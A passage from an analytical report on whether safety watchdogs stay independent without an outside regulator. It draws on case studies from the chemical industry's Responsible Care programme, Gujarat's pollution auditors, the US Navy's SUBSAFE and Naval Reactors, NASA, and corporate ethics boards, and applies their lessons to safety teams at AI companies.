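Every plant in the sample, including the lightly inspected ones, had a regulator that could visit and impose penalties, and the plants had promised that regulator they would police themselves. The results therefore don't show what happens without a regulator. Extending the trend down to no inspections suggests that self-policing would achieve little. But companies that never had a regulator might have developed other ways of holding themselves to their word, and the sample doesn't include any. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

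### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the programme that chemical companies created after Bhopal, is a test case for self-regulation in which the industry itself imposes almost no penalties. King and Lenox describe how it began in the United States in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and people didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

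The six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Members had to keep reducing waste but chose how much, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the industry association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

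Large American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA every year. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same business. After joining, they improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the annual rate of decline rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members.

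When King and Lenox compared each company with itself in other years, the effect of membership on relative performance was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. So the data don't firmly establish that the programme did harm, but they show no sign that it reduced pollution.

#### Did dirty companies simply join?

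A company that expects trouble reducing its pollution might join Responsible Care to learn from others. It would then improve slowly whether or not the programme worked. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by using the fact that companies decide whether to join, while pollution happens at individual plants. If Dow Chemical came under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company might join, but that pressure shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Pressure on a company's other plants can therefore predict a plant's membership without reflecting that plant's own difficulties.

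The results published in 2013 cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut pollution by an average of 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, membership raised the toxicity of air pollution per employee by 7–9% in several versions of the test and did not reduce it in the others. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore better established than the size of the increase.

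The method would give misleading results if Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, because the pressure would then directly raise pollution there. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that what happens at one plant doesn't affect the others in this way. Their statistical checks support this assumption but don't prove it.

King and Lenox suggest that joining could make a company pollute more because membership shields it from criticism. Outsiders who can't see what each company does will give all members some credit, and after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. A company that joined because it feared its critics can then make less effort to cut pollution. An AI company could get similar protection from an industry safety pledge if outsiders couldn't tell which signatories kept it.

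#### Accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found the opposite for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers workplace accidents that had to be reported because they killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Its published estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave 0.66 per 100 plants, less than a quarter as many.

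The size of the effect is thus quite uncertain, but both estimates are in the programme's favour. The results for pollution and accidents most likely differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and stops production, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. This roughly fits Braithwaite's argument that companies left to police themselves will stop the violations that cost them money.

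This is the best evidence from the chemical industry that self-regulation can work without an industry body that punishes anyone. It isn't evidence about an industry without a regulator, because government rules covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

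#### Bringing in outside certifiers

In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from outside auditors. The rule took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditing firms visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and members have to renew their certificates every three years.

Certification seems to have made little difference to emissions or accidents. The final version of Vidovic and colleagues' study (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small benefits, particularly the one on accidents,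 because accidents are rare.

The result may be due to what the auditors certify, which is that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They don't set a limit on emissions, so a plant could pass without reducing its own. Outside audits alone may also do little if their findings have few consequences. Vidovic and colleagues note that critics had long doubted the association's threat to expel members because it had never expelled any.

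### The auditors of Gujarat

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat were mostly worthless, even though the state had outside auditors and a regulator with severe penalties. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

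In the audit system studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), factories chose and paid their own auditors. The paper found that an audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. According to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

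With the board's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random and changed the auditors' position there:

| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money |
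| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Checks on the readings | Very few | A second team returned unannounced to measure 20% of them again |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

In the ordinary system, where factories paid their own auditors, 29% of the readings falsely put a factory within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them, so better auditors don't seem to explain the drop.

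About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the experimental group. The reduction was modest overall but concentrated among the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

The board could already inspect and impose sanctions, but it still got false information. It got the truth only after someone changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, which corresponds roughly to two of the five parts of independence, protection from removal and resources. But honest auditors probably reduced pollution because a regulator read their reports and could act on them. The experiment had no group of factories with honest auditors and no regulator, so it can't show whether embarrassment or customers would have had the same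 effect.

The auditors were also outsiders with other clients. An employee with one employer is easier to pressure, so dependence could have a larger effect inside a company. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others to work. Repeat measurements do little if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, and a generous fee does little if the factory can pay a bribe on top. Copying only one of the changes, such as a pooled fee for the auditors that AI companies hire, might therefore achieve much less.

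Gujarat's regulator reformed the audit system in 2015 and required random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong.

### From pollution to rare catastrophes

Pollution is easy to study because factories produce it every day and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to show much about a company. The accident research dealt with this problem by using 14 years of data from nearly 3,000 plants, but the events it counted were ones that put a few people in hospital, so it could not test whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely.

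The effect of safety teams would be much harder to detect in frontier AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that strong safety teams would halve that risk. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 55% with weak teams and 74% with strong ones, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the teams were strong. Managers would have the same difficulty as researchers, because the only visible result of ignoring a safety team would probably be faster releases.

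The accident results give some reason for optimism, since a catastrophe would also hurt the company that caused it. But a company can't lose more than it has, and much of the harm would fall on other people, as it does with pollution. Managers may also discount a loss that has never happened to them, whereas a chemical company with dozens of plants sees accidents often enough to learn from them.

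The finding about who pays the checker probably applies best to AI. Auditors in Gujarat shaded their figures even though another team could have measured the same chimney ten days later. Someone who judges whether an AI model is safe to release has more room to shade the result, because much of the work is opinion. The remedy applies less well. A second team could rerun the tests on a model and catch invented or careless results, much as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat, but it could not check in the same way whether a model that passes is safe.

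## The US Navy and NASA: safety authorities with no outside regulator

Every company discussed so far had a regulator, even if a distant one. The US Navy and NASA come closer to having none. No outside agency decides whether a naval reactor is safe to run, a submarine safe to dive or a NASA spacecraft safe to carry a crew. The Navy has kept strong safety authorities for decades, which makes it the best apparent counterexample to the dependence thesis. NASA, which answers to the same President and Congress, lost two Space Shuttles and fourteen astronauts.

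### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it and ran it for more than thirty years. When he retired in early 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement.

The order puts one director in charge for eight years. The director must have technical experience with naval reactors and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. Both secretaries must agree to end the term early, so no admiral or single cabinet member can remove a director they find inconvenient. A later president could normally cancel an executive order by issuing another, but Congress gave this one the force of law in 1984. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the current version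 of that law, keeps the order in force "until changed by law".

The director oversees the design, purchase, testing and repair of the reactors and also writes and enforces their safety rules, which is an unusual combination. Some banks avoid a similar one by not letting their risk officers approve loans. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which looked to the Navy for lessons after the second Shuttle loss, treats the combination as a strength in its *Report Volume I* (2003), because the engineers who set the technical requirements can't leave safety to another office.

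Naval Reactors mainly oversees other people's work. The fleet operates the ships from day to day, but Naval Reactors sets the limits, and its director has a say in who runs the reactors. To a submarine captain, the office must look a lot like an external regulator, so the captain's compliance is poor evidence that an organization can stay safe without an enforcer.

It is less clear who would stop a director. Inside the office, this depends on custom. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that leaders ask for minority opinions and that, if nobody offers one, management has to examine the decision critically itself. The executive order doesn't mention this custom, so a director could let it lapse.

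By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. American civilian plants had about half as many reactor-years by then and had had one major accident, at Three Mile Island. If naval reactors had the same accident rate, they would have had about a one-in-seven chance of a clean record. The figures are therefore evidence in the Navy's favour, but not proof that its system is safer than civilian licensing. A record without accidents also doesn't mean that everyone followed the rules. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and forged the records, and it removed the captain.

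The NRC and its committee of reactor experts review new naval designs, but they can only advise. Congress has done more. In the early 1950s Navy promotion boards twice passed over Rickover, who had made many enemies, which would soon have forced him to retire. Senators held up other officers' promotions until the Navy gave way. Rickover kept his job because people outside the Navy could make it hard for the Navy to remove him. This is roughly what the dependence thesis predicts, except that these people were legislators rather than regulators.

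### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Less than two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine can keep water out and resurface if it floods. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, explains what went wrong and how the programme works.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in total. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. The yard had good evidence of a widespread fault, but the tests could hardly have stopped the submarine from sailing, because they were allowed only if they didn't delay it.

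SUBSAFE is in effect a licensing system inside the Navy, in which three offices have to agree before a submarine sails. A technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exceptions. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule and assembles the evidence that the submarine complies. A safety and quality office audits the work. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two in the room, and any of the three can halt the process until they have resolved a problem. The submarine needs this approval before its sea trials, and a second review before it can operate without restrictions.

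The three offices are only partly separate. The safety office and the technical representative both belong to the undersea warfare directorate, whose head certifies submarines after major repairs. A different directorate, Sullivan's, has final authority over the technical requirements.

The Navy's rule about evidence may matter more than its organisation chart. Workers sign for what they have done, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Sullivan explained that the Navy will not certify work that lacks these records, however skilled the workers were. The programme manager has to prove that a weld meets the standard, without the safety officer first having to prove that it is dangerous, and a missing record is enough to hold up the ship.

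Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen in the next forty years. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and had no SUBSAFE certificate. Most of the earlier losses were older diesel boats, so better technology would have prevented some of them anyway, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

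#### Erosion, an idle submarine and false steel tests

By the mid-1980s SUBSAFE was eroding. Sullivan told Congress that reviewers had found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy ordered an evaluation of the programme in 1984 and set up the independent safety and quality office in September 1985, four months before the Challenger disaster made the matter more urgent. This is probably the best evidence in the Navy's history against the dependence thesis, because the Navy noticed the erosion and acted on it without a regulator telling it to, although it took about twenty years to do so.

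The Navy has also accepted a safety objection that took a submarine out of service. Submarines need regular inspections to stay certified, and only a shipyard can do some of them. In 2017 the attack submarine USS Boise lost its certification to dive because the yards had no room for its overhaul. The Navy kept it tied up for years instead of granting a waiver to ease the problem in the short run, even though commanders wanted more submarines than they had.

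The worst known failure came from a supplier. The head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017, according to the US Justice Department. The false results covered at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. SUBSAFE certifies submarines based on signed records, which makes it vulnerable to false ones. The Navy's audits missed these for 32 years, until a laboratory employee at the foundry noticed altered results. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million in 2020, and a court later sent the metallurgist to prison. These penalties came from outside the Navy, because federal prosecutors can punish people who falsify SUBSAFE records even though the program has no outside regulator.

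Funding is another weakness. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures". Two months later, Sullivan told Congress that the Navy's engineering command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300. After further compulsory downsizing, he was worried about the command's ability to check the quality of submarine work.

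### What the Columbia inquiry found at NASA

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers on the ground asked for images of the damage, which might have proved that the Shuttle was in danger. Managers refused, and the engineers had to prove the danger without the images. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, would instead have required proof that the Shuttle was safe.

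NASA's safety staff stayed largely silent during Columbia's final flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed their position in the organisation more than their character. The Shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so its managers decided how much oversight of their own work to buy. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and was supposed to assess his own activities independently. The programme could also waive its own standards. Of 4,222 hazards in the most critical category, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

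Outsiders had been telling NASA about this for a long time:

| Year | Who raised it | What NASA did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | The Rogers Commission, after Challenger, recommends a safety office with direct authority and its own staff | Creates the office without direct authority, and leaves other safety staff dependent on programmes and centres for money |
| 1990 | Congress's auditor questions the centres' funding and favours paying for safety centrally | Keeps the old funding |
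| 1999 | A review team chartered by NASA finds the safety organisation insufficiently independent | Forms another team to plan improvements |
| 2002 | A task force proposes giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch | Launches Columbia six months later without such a body |

In the model of an override, q was close to 1 because reviewers kept finding the problem and publishing it. L was small because none of them could impose consequences on NASA for ignoring them. The reviewers also weren't always right. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, concluded in 1996 that handing much of the Shuttle's operation to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

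The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority similar to the Navy's. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Warwick's report quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff.

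### NASA's technical authority since Columbia

NASA began by copying the Navy. In 2005 it gave selected engineers, working under the chief engineer, formal warrants to set standards and approve exceptions. A year later it moved that authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. An engineer who disagrees with a project manager can now appeal up a separate chain to the chief engineer and finally to NASA's administrator. Safety and crew health have similar chains. Engineers close to the hardware probably make better-informed decisions, but dividing authority among the centres is a looser arrangement than the single central body that the board recommended. The engineers' chain and the project managers' chain also both end with the administrator, who is responsible for the schedule.

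The system offers people "an alternate avenue that's not their project manager or program manager", a source at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told CNN in a report carried by KVIA. In 2024 several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried its first two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home, but NASA sent it back empty and kept the astronauts on the station for months. The choice was embarrassing and costly, and the Shuttle managers of 2003 might not have made it.

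Even so, NASA did not declare a mishap during the flight, and the advisory panel later found confusion over who owned the risk, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. In February 2026 NASA classified the mission as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Later that month the panel's annual report listed technical authority, staffing, budgets and purchasing among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

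In Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, a July 2025 protest against budget cuts, current and former NASA staff formally dissented from any change to technical authority "driven by anything other than safety and mission assurance". NASA's press secretary replied that the agency would never compromise on safety and would protect safety-critical jobs (Chang, 2025, *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent*).

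In May 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, reorganised the agency. NASA (2026) announced that the associate administrator, its most senior civil servant, would also be chief engineer, which it said would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". The change has some merit. Columbia Gorge News explained that the heads of NASA's missions now report directly to Isaacman instead of through the associate administrator, so the new chief engineer doesn't manage them. A former NASA official quoted in *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) thought the structure looked reasonable. But the associate administrator also supervises the directors of the field centres. One person now has less time for each job, and conflicts between the two jobs will be hidden from everyone else.

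The NASA administrator could make the change with an announcement, while ending the Naval Reactors director's responsibility for reactor safety would take an act of Congress.

The panel had considered the Artemis III Moon landing too risky, and Isaacman turned the mission into a practice flight in Earth orbit. In this important case, the agency's decision matched the panel's concern. The next test is Artemis IV, which is now the first landing and is planned for 2028. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel said it would recommend re-examining that mission too, but the panel can't hold up the launch. NASA requires the new lander to make only one landing without a crew, followed by an engine restart, and doesn't require it to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants astronauts on the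 Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China gets there.

### Which conditions explain the difference

Four conditions might explain how a state body can check itself: a law its managers can't change, a political superior, no competitor, and a mission that one accident could end.

| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | NASA's technical authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law that managers can't change | Yes | No, the Navy writes the manual | No, NASA writes the policy |
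| Political superior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competitor | Foreign navies, but rarely a fixed date to beat | The same | China, with a target date |
| One accident could end the mission | Possibly, since ports could refuse nuclear ships | Less likely, since the fleet survived Thresher | Yes for a programme, less so for the agency |

A political superior can't explain the difference between the Navy and NASA, because NASA has one too. Fear of an accident doesn't explain much either. The Shuttle's managers knew that losing another crew might end the programme, but before the Columbia accident many successful flights had persuaded them that foam was a maintenance problem. The government decided to retire the Shuttle after that accident. A legal guarantee helps Naval Reactors, but SUBSAFE has lasted without one.

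The Navy and NASA differ more clearly in schedule and budget pressure. The Navy can usually let a submarine sail a month late, and the people who grant exceptions to its safety rules don't have to keep the programme on budget. Many submarine designers and senior managers also share the risk by going on sea trials, and 17 of the people who died on Thresher were civilians. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

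#### Is Congress an outside enforcer?

Congress has rough equivalents of a regulator's three powers. It can inspect through hearings and auditors, withhold a programme's funding, and punish officials by blocking promotions, as it did to help Rickover. The President can dismiss the head of NASA or, with the two secretaries, replace the director of Naval Reactors. In all three arrangements, therefore, outsiders have power over the organisation.

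But Congress doesn't approve each dive or launch, and its attention tends to follow disasters. It held hearings on Thresher in 1963 and 1964. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that after Columbia, a House committee questioned the admirals behind both Navy programmes about what NASA could learn from them. In the seventeen years between the two Shuttle accidents, Congress's auditor pointed out the funding problem, but Congress didn't make NASA fix it. Politicians also create some of the pressure that safety staff have to resist. The date of the next Moon landing depends partly on a president's term, and in 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 23%.

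SUBSAFE is strong evidence against the literal dependence thesis, that internal safety independence needs an external regulator. It has no such regulator, yet it has outlasted many changes of leadership, recovered from erosion and kept a valuable submarine in port. The evidence is not conclusive, because SUBSAFE's staffing has been insecure and Sullivan's account describes no special protection against removing its safety officials. The thesis is easier to defend if it requires only some outside body that can impose serious consequences for backsliding. But that version is much harder to test, since almost every organisation answers to somebody, and the NASA case shows that such a body can watch for years without acting.

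#### What a private company could copy

A company could copy much of SUBSAFE's design. It could separate the people who set safety requirements from those responsible for the launch date, let either group stop a release, and refuse to release anything without complete test records. It could also fund its safety team centrally and give the head of safety an eight-year contract that only two separate bodies could end. But the company would still face competitors, and its board could later rewrite most of these rules, whereas the Navy can't repeal the law behind Naval Reactors.

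It could also hire an outside checker with no stake in the schedule. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation funded by the US government, examines Air Force rockets and sends the Air Force a letter verifying that each one is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial ones. Differences between the rockets may explain some of the gap. Unlike a company racing a rival, the Air Force could generally delay a launch until the letter arrived.

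SUBSAFE also has a narrower job than an AI safety team. It covers only preventing flooding and recovering from it, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. Engineers know what pressure a pipe joint must withstand and can test whether it does. An AI company can demand evidence for every release, but its safety team first has to decide what evidence would show that a model is safe. A chief executive who wants to release the model quickly can dispute that decision much more easily than a failed pressure test.

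## Companies that set up independent watchdogs by choice

Like the Navy with SUBSAFE, some private companies have set up watchdogs that no law required. Google, the police equipment maker Axon, the New York Times and Meta each gave outsiders the job of advising or criticising the company. No agency would have penalised any of them for ending the arrangement.

Four cases are a small sample, and they are easy to study mainly because they led to public disputes. A watchdog that quietly talks managers out of a bad product leaves much less evidence, so watchdogs may do better than these cases suggest. However, much of the good news about these four comes from the watchdogs themselves, which biases the evidence in the other direction.

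### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced on 26 March 2019 that it had recruited outside experts to advise it on AI (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). It had no power over any product. Within a week one member had declined the invitation, Time reported, and thousands of employees were demanding the removal of another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google closed the council by adding a note to the top of the blog post that had announced it.

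Google's council never gave any advice, so nobody knows how management would have treated advice it disliked. Google could close the council within nine days because nothing except the announcement committed it to keeping the council. The pressure to close it came largely from Google's own staff, whom the company needed far more than it needed the council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, listened to its AI ethics board for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Few people outside the company would have noticed this second success if the board's members hadn't mentioned it.

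In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon could ignore the vote, so they also specified the controls a trial would need. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and considered the announcement a breach of its commitment to consult them. Nine of them resigned four days after the announcement. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it and left because of the larger plan or the way Axon announced it.

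MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the drone could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith paused the project on the day of the resignations. The members thus achieved more by resigning than by voting, but they could not repeat the tactic. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that matched faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this early research, not a product launch. Even so, the company had begun to reverse the board's best-known success about three and a half years after most of its members left.

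### The New York Times public editor

The New York Times created the post of public editor in 2003, after its reporter Jayson Blair invented or plagiarised parts of dozens of articles. The public editor investigated readers' complaints and criticised the newspaper in its own pages, and the newsroom's editors had no say over the conclusions. Daniel Okrent, the first public editor, came from magazines and books and took the job for a fixed 18 months. A fixed term gives a critic some protection from dismissal. It also removes the hope of promotion, which had weakened the risk directors at HBOS.

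Okrent used this freedom within months. In May 2004 he wrote that the paper's poor reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 invasion was a failure of the institution, not of individual reporters.

The public editor could ask questions, but nobody had to answer them. In December 2005 the Times revealed that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants, and admitted that it had held the story for a year. Okrent's successor, Byron Calame, sent 28 questions about the delay to the executive editor and then to the publisher. Both declined to answer, and Calame told readers so. The following August the executive editor finally acknowledged that the paper had had the story before the 2004 presidential election.

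A later public editor, Margaret Sullivan, repeatedly criticised the paper's use of anonymous sources. The Times tightened its rules on them in March 2016, but by then relying on such sources had caused two embarrassing front-page errors, so the editors had reasons besides her criticism to act.

On 31 May 2017 Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of The New York Times, abolished the post of public editor. He argued in a memo to staff that readers on the internet now served as a "modern watchdog", but readers can't question an editor about how a mistake happened, and it isn't news when an editor ignores them. The sixth public editor, Liz Spayd, left that week, about a year earlier than planned. No particular column seems to have provoked the decision. The paper was cutting editing jobs at the time, and other newspapers had already dropped similar posts. The post had lasted more than thirteen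 years under three executive editors, but the fixed term gave no protection once the publisher wanted to end the post.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave up more control than the other three companies. Its Oversight Board, which took its first cases in October 2020, decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board's charter makes these rulings binding unless carrying them out would break the law (Oversight Board, 2023). The board can only advise on the policies behind the rulings, and Meta must reply publicly to that advice within 60 days.

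A committee of Meta's Oversight Board picks new members, who serve three-year terms. Trustees can dismiss a member for misconduct but not for a ruling. Changes to the charter require the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board.

The board's money is held in a trust, and Meta can't take back what it has paid in. But the trust agreement, as amended in the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), doesn't require anyone to add more for running costs. Meta also appoints the trustees. Under the original agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), Meta could tell most of them to resign, without giving a reason, in the six months after each five-year term. The board therefore only partly meets Tech Policy Press's conditions on funding and membership. It doesn't meet the condition on standards, because Meta writes the content policies and can change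 them whenever it likes.

#### The board's record

Meta's Oversight Board had published more than 200 decisions and 317 recommendations by December 2025, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta has kept its promise to obey the decisions and has implemented 75% of the recommendations. Some of these recommendations had measurable effects. For example, Meta used to remove an Iranian protest slogan that can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". After the board persuaded it to allow the slogan during protests, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29%.

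The 75% figure counts easy and difficult recommendations equally, and Meta can implement a recommendation without doing everything the board wanted. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta for a framework for judging how well it protects elections, including public measurements. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had built one. In October 2026 the board complained that Meta still published mostly counts of activity, such as accounts removed, which don't show whether its enforcement works (Oversight Board, 2026).

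The board faced its hardest test on 7 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, when Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. Platformer reported that the board had not expected the announcement. The board first welcomed the review of fact-checking, a reaction that Verfassungsblog (2025) called relatively mild. In April the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights. Meta kept the changes, and the board could not overturn them because its binding powers cover individual posts, not Meta's rules.

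Meta later asked the board about extending Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, to other countries. The board warned in March 2026 that the notes "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checking, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026). FinanzNachrichten (2026), a German financial news site, reported that by September Meta was planning to test them in 16 Latin American countries. A test is more cautious than a full launch, so the advice may have had some effect.

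#### Money and criticism in 2026

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases. On 28 May, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new funding would keep the board running through 2028. Rooprai and Singh reported for Reuters that the new funding was $13 million.

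Meta committed $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Some of that may be left over, but $13 million is less than half of one year's payment. Meta can shrink the board this way without withdrawing any money from the trust.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, told Platformer that the funding arrangement makes members less willing to push back. In 2025 the board stayed silent about reports that Meta's chatbots could hold "sensual" conversations with children and that the company expected to earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this reporting. Carozza explained the board's reticence differently, saying it had behaved too much like a court and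 waited for cases to arrive.

The board hasn't been silent since the $13 million, though. Its complaint about elections came five months later. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024), a critical assessment, also found that the board had achieved meaningful independence from Meta. The need for money may affect the board's choice of subjects more than its conclusions.

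### Cheap and expensive objections

Measured on the five parts of independence, the watchdogs differed a good deal:

| | Google's council | Axon's board | Times public editor | Oversight Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to information | Never tested | Saw some plans early, but Axon bypassed it on the larger drone plan | Could ask, but editors could refuse | Meta supplies what the board "reasonably" needs |
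| Reporting line | To Google | To Axon, with some public reports | Directly to readers | Publishes its rulings and advice |
| Resources | None secured | None secured | Paid by the newspaper | Money in a trust, but no duty to add more |
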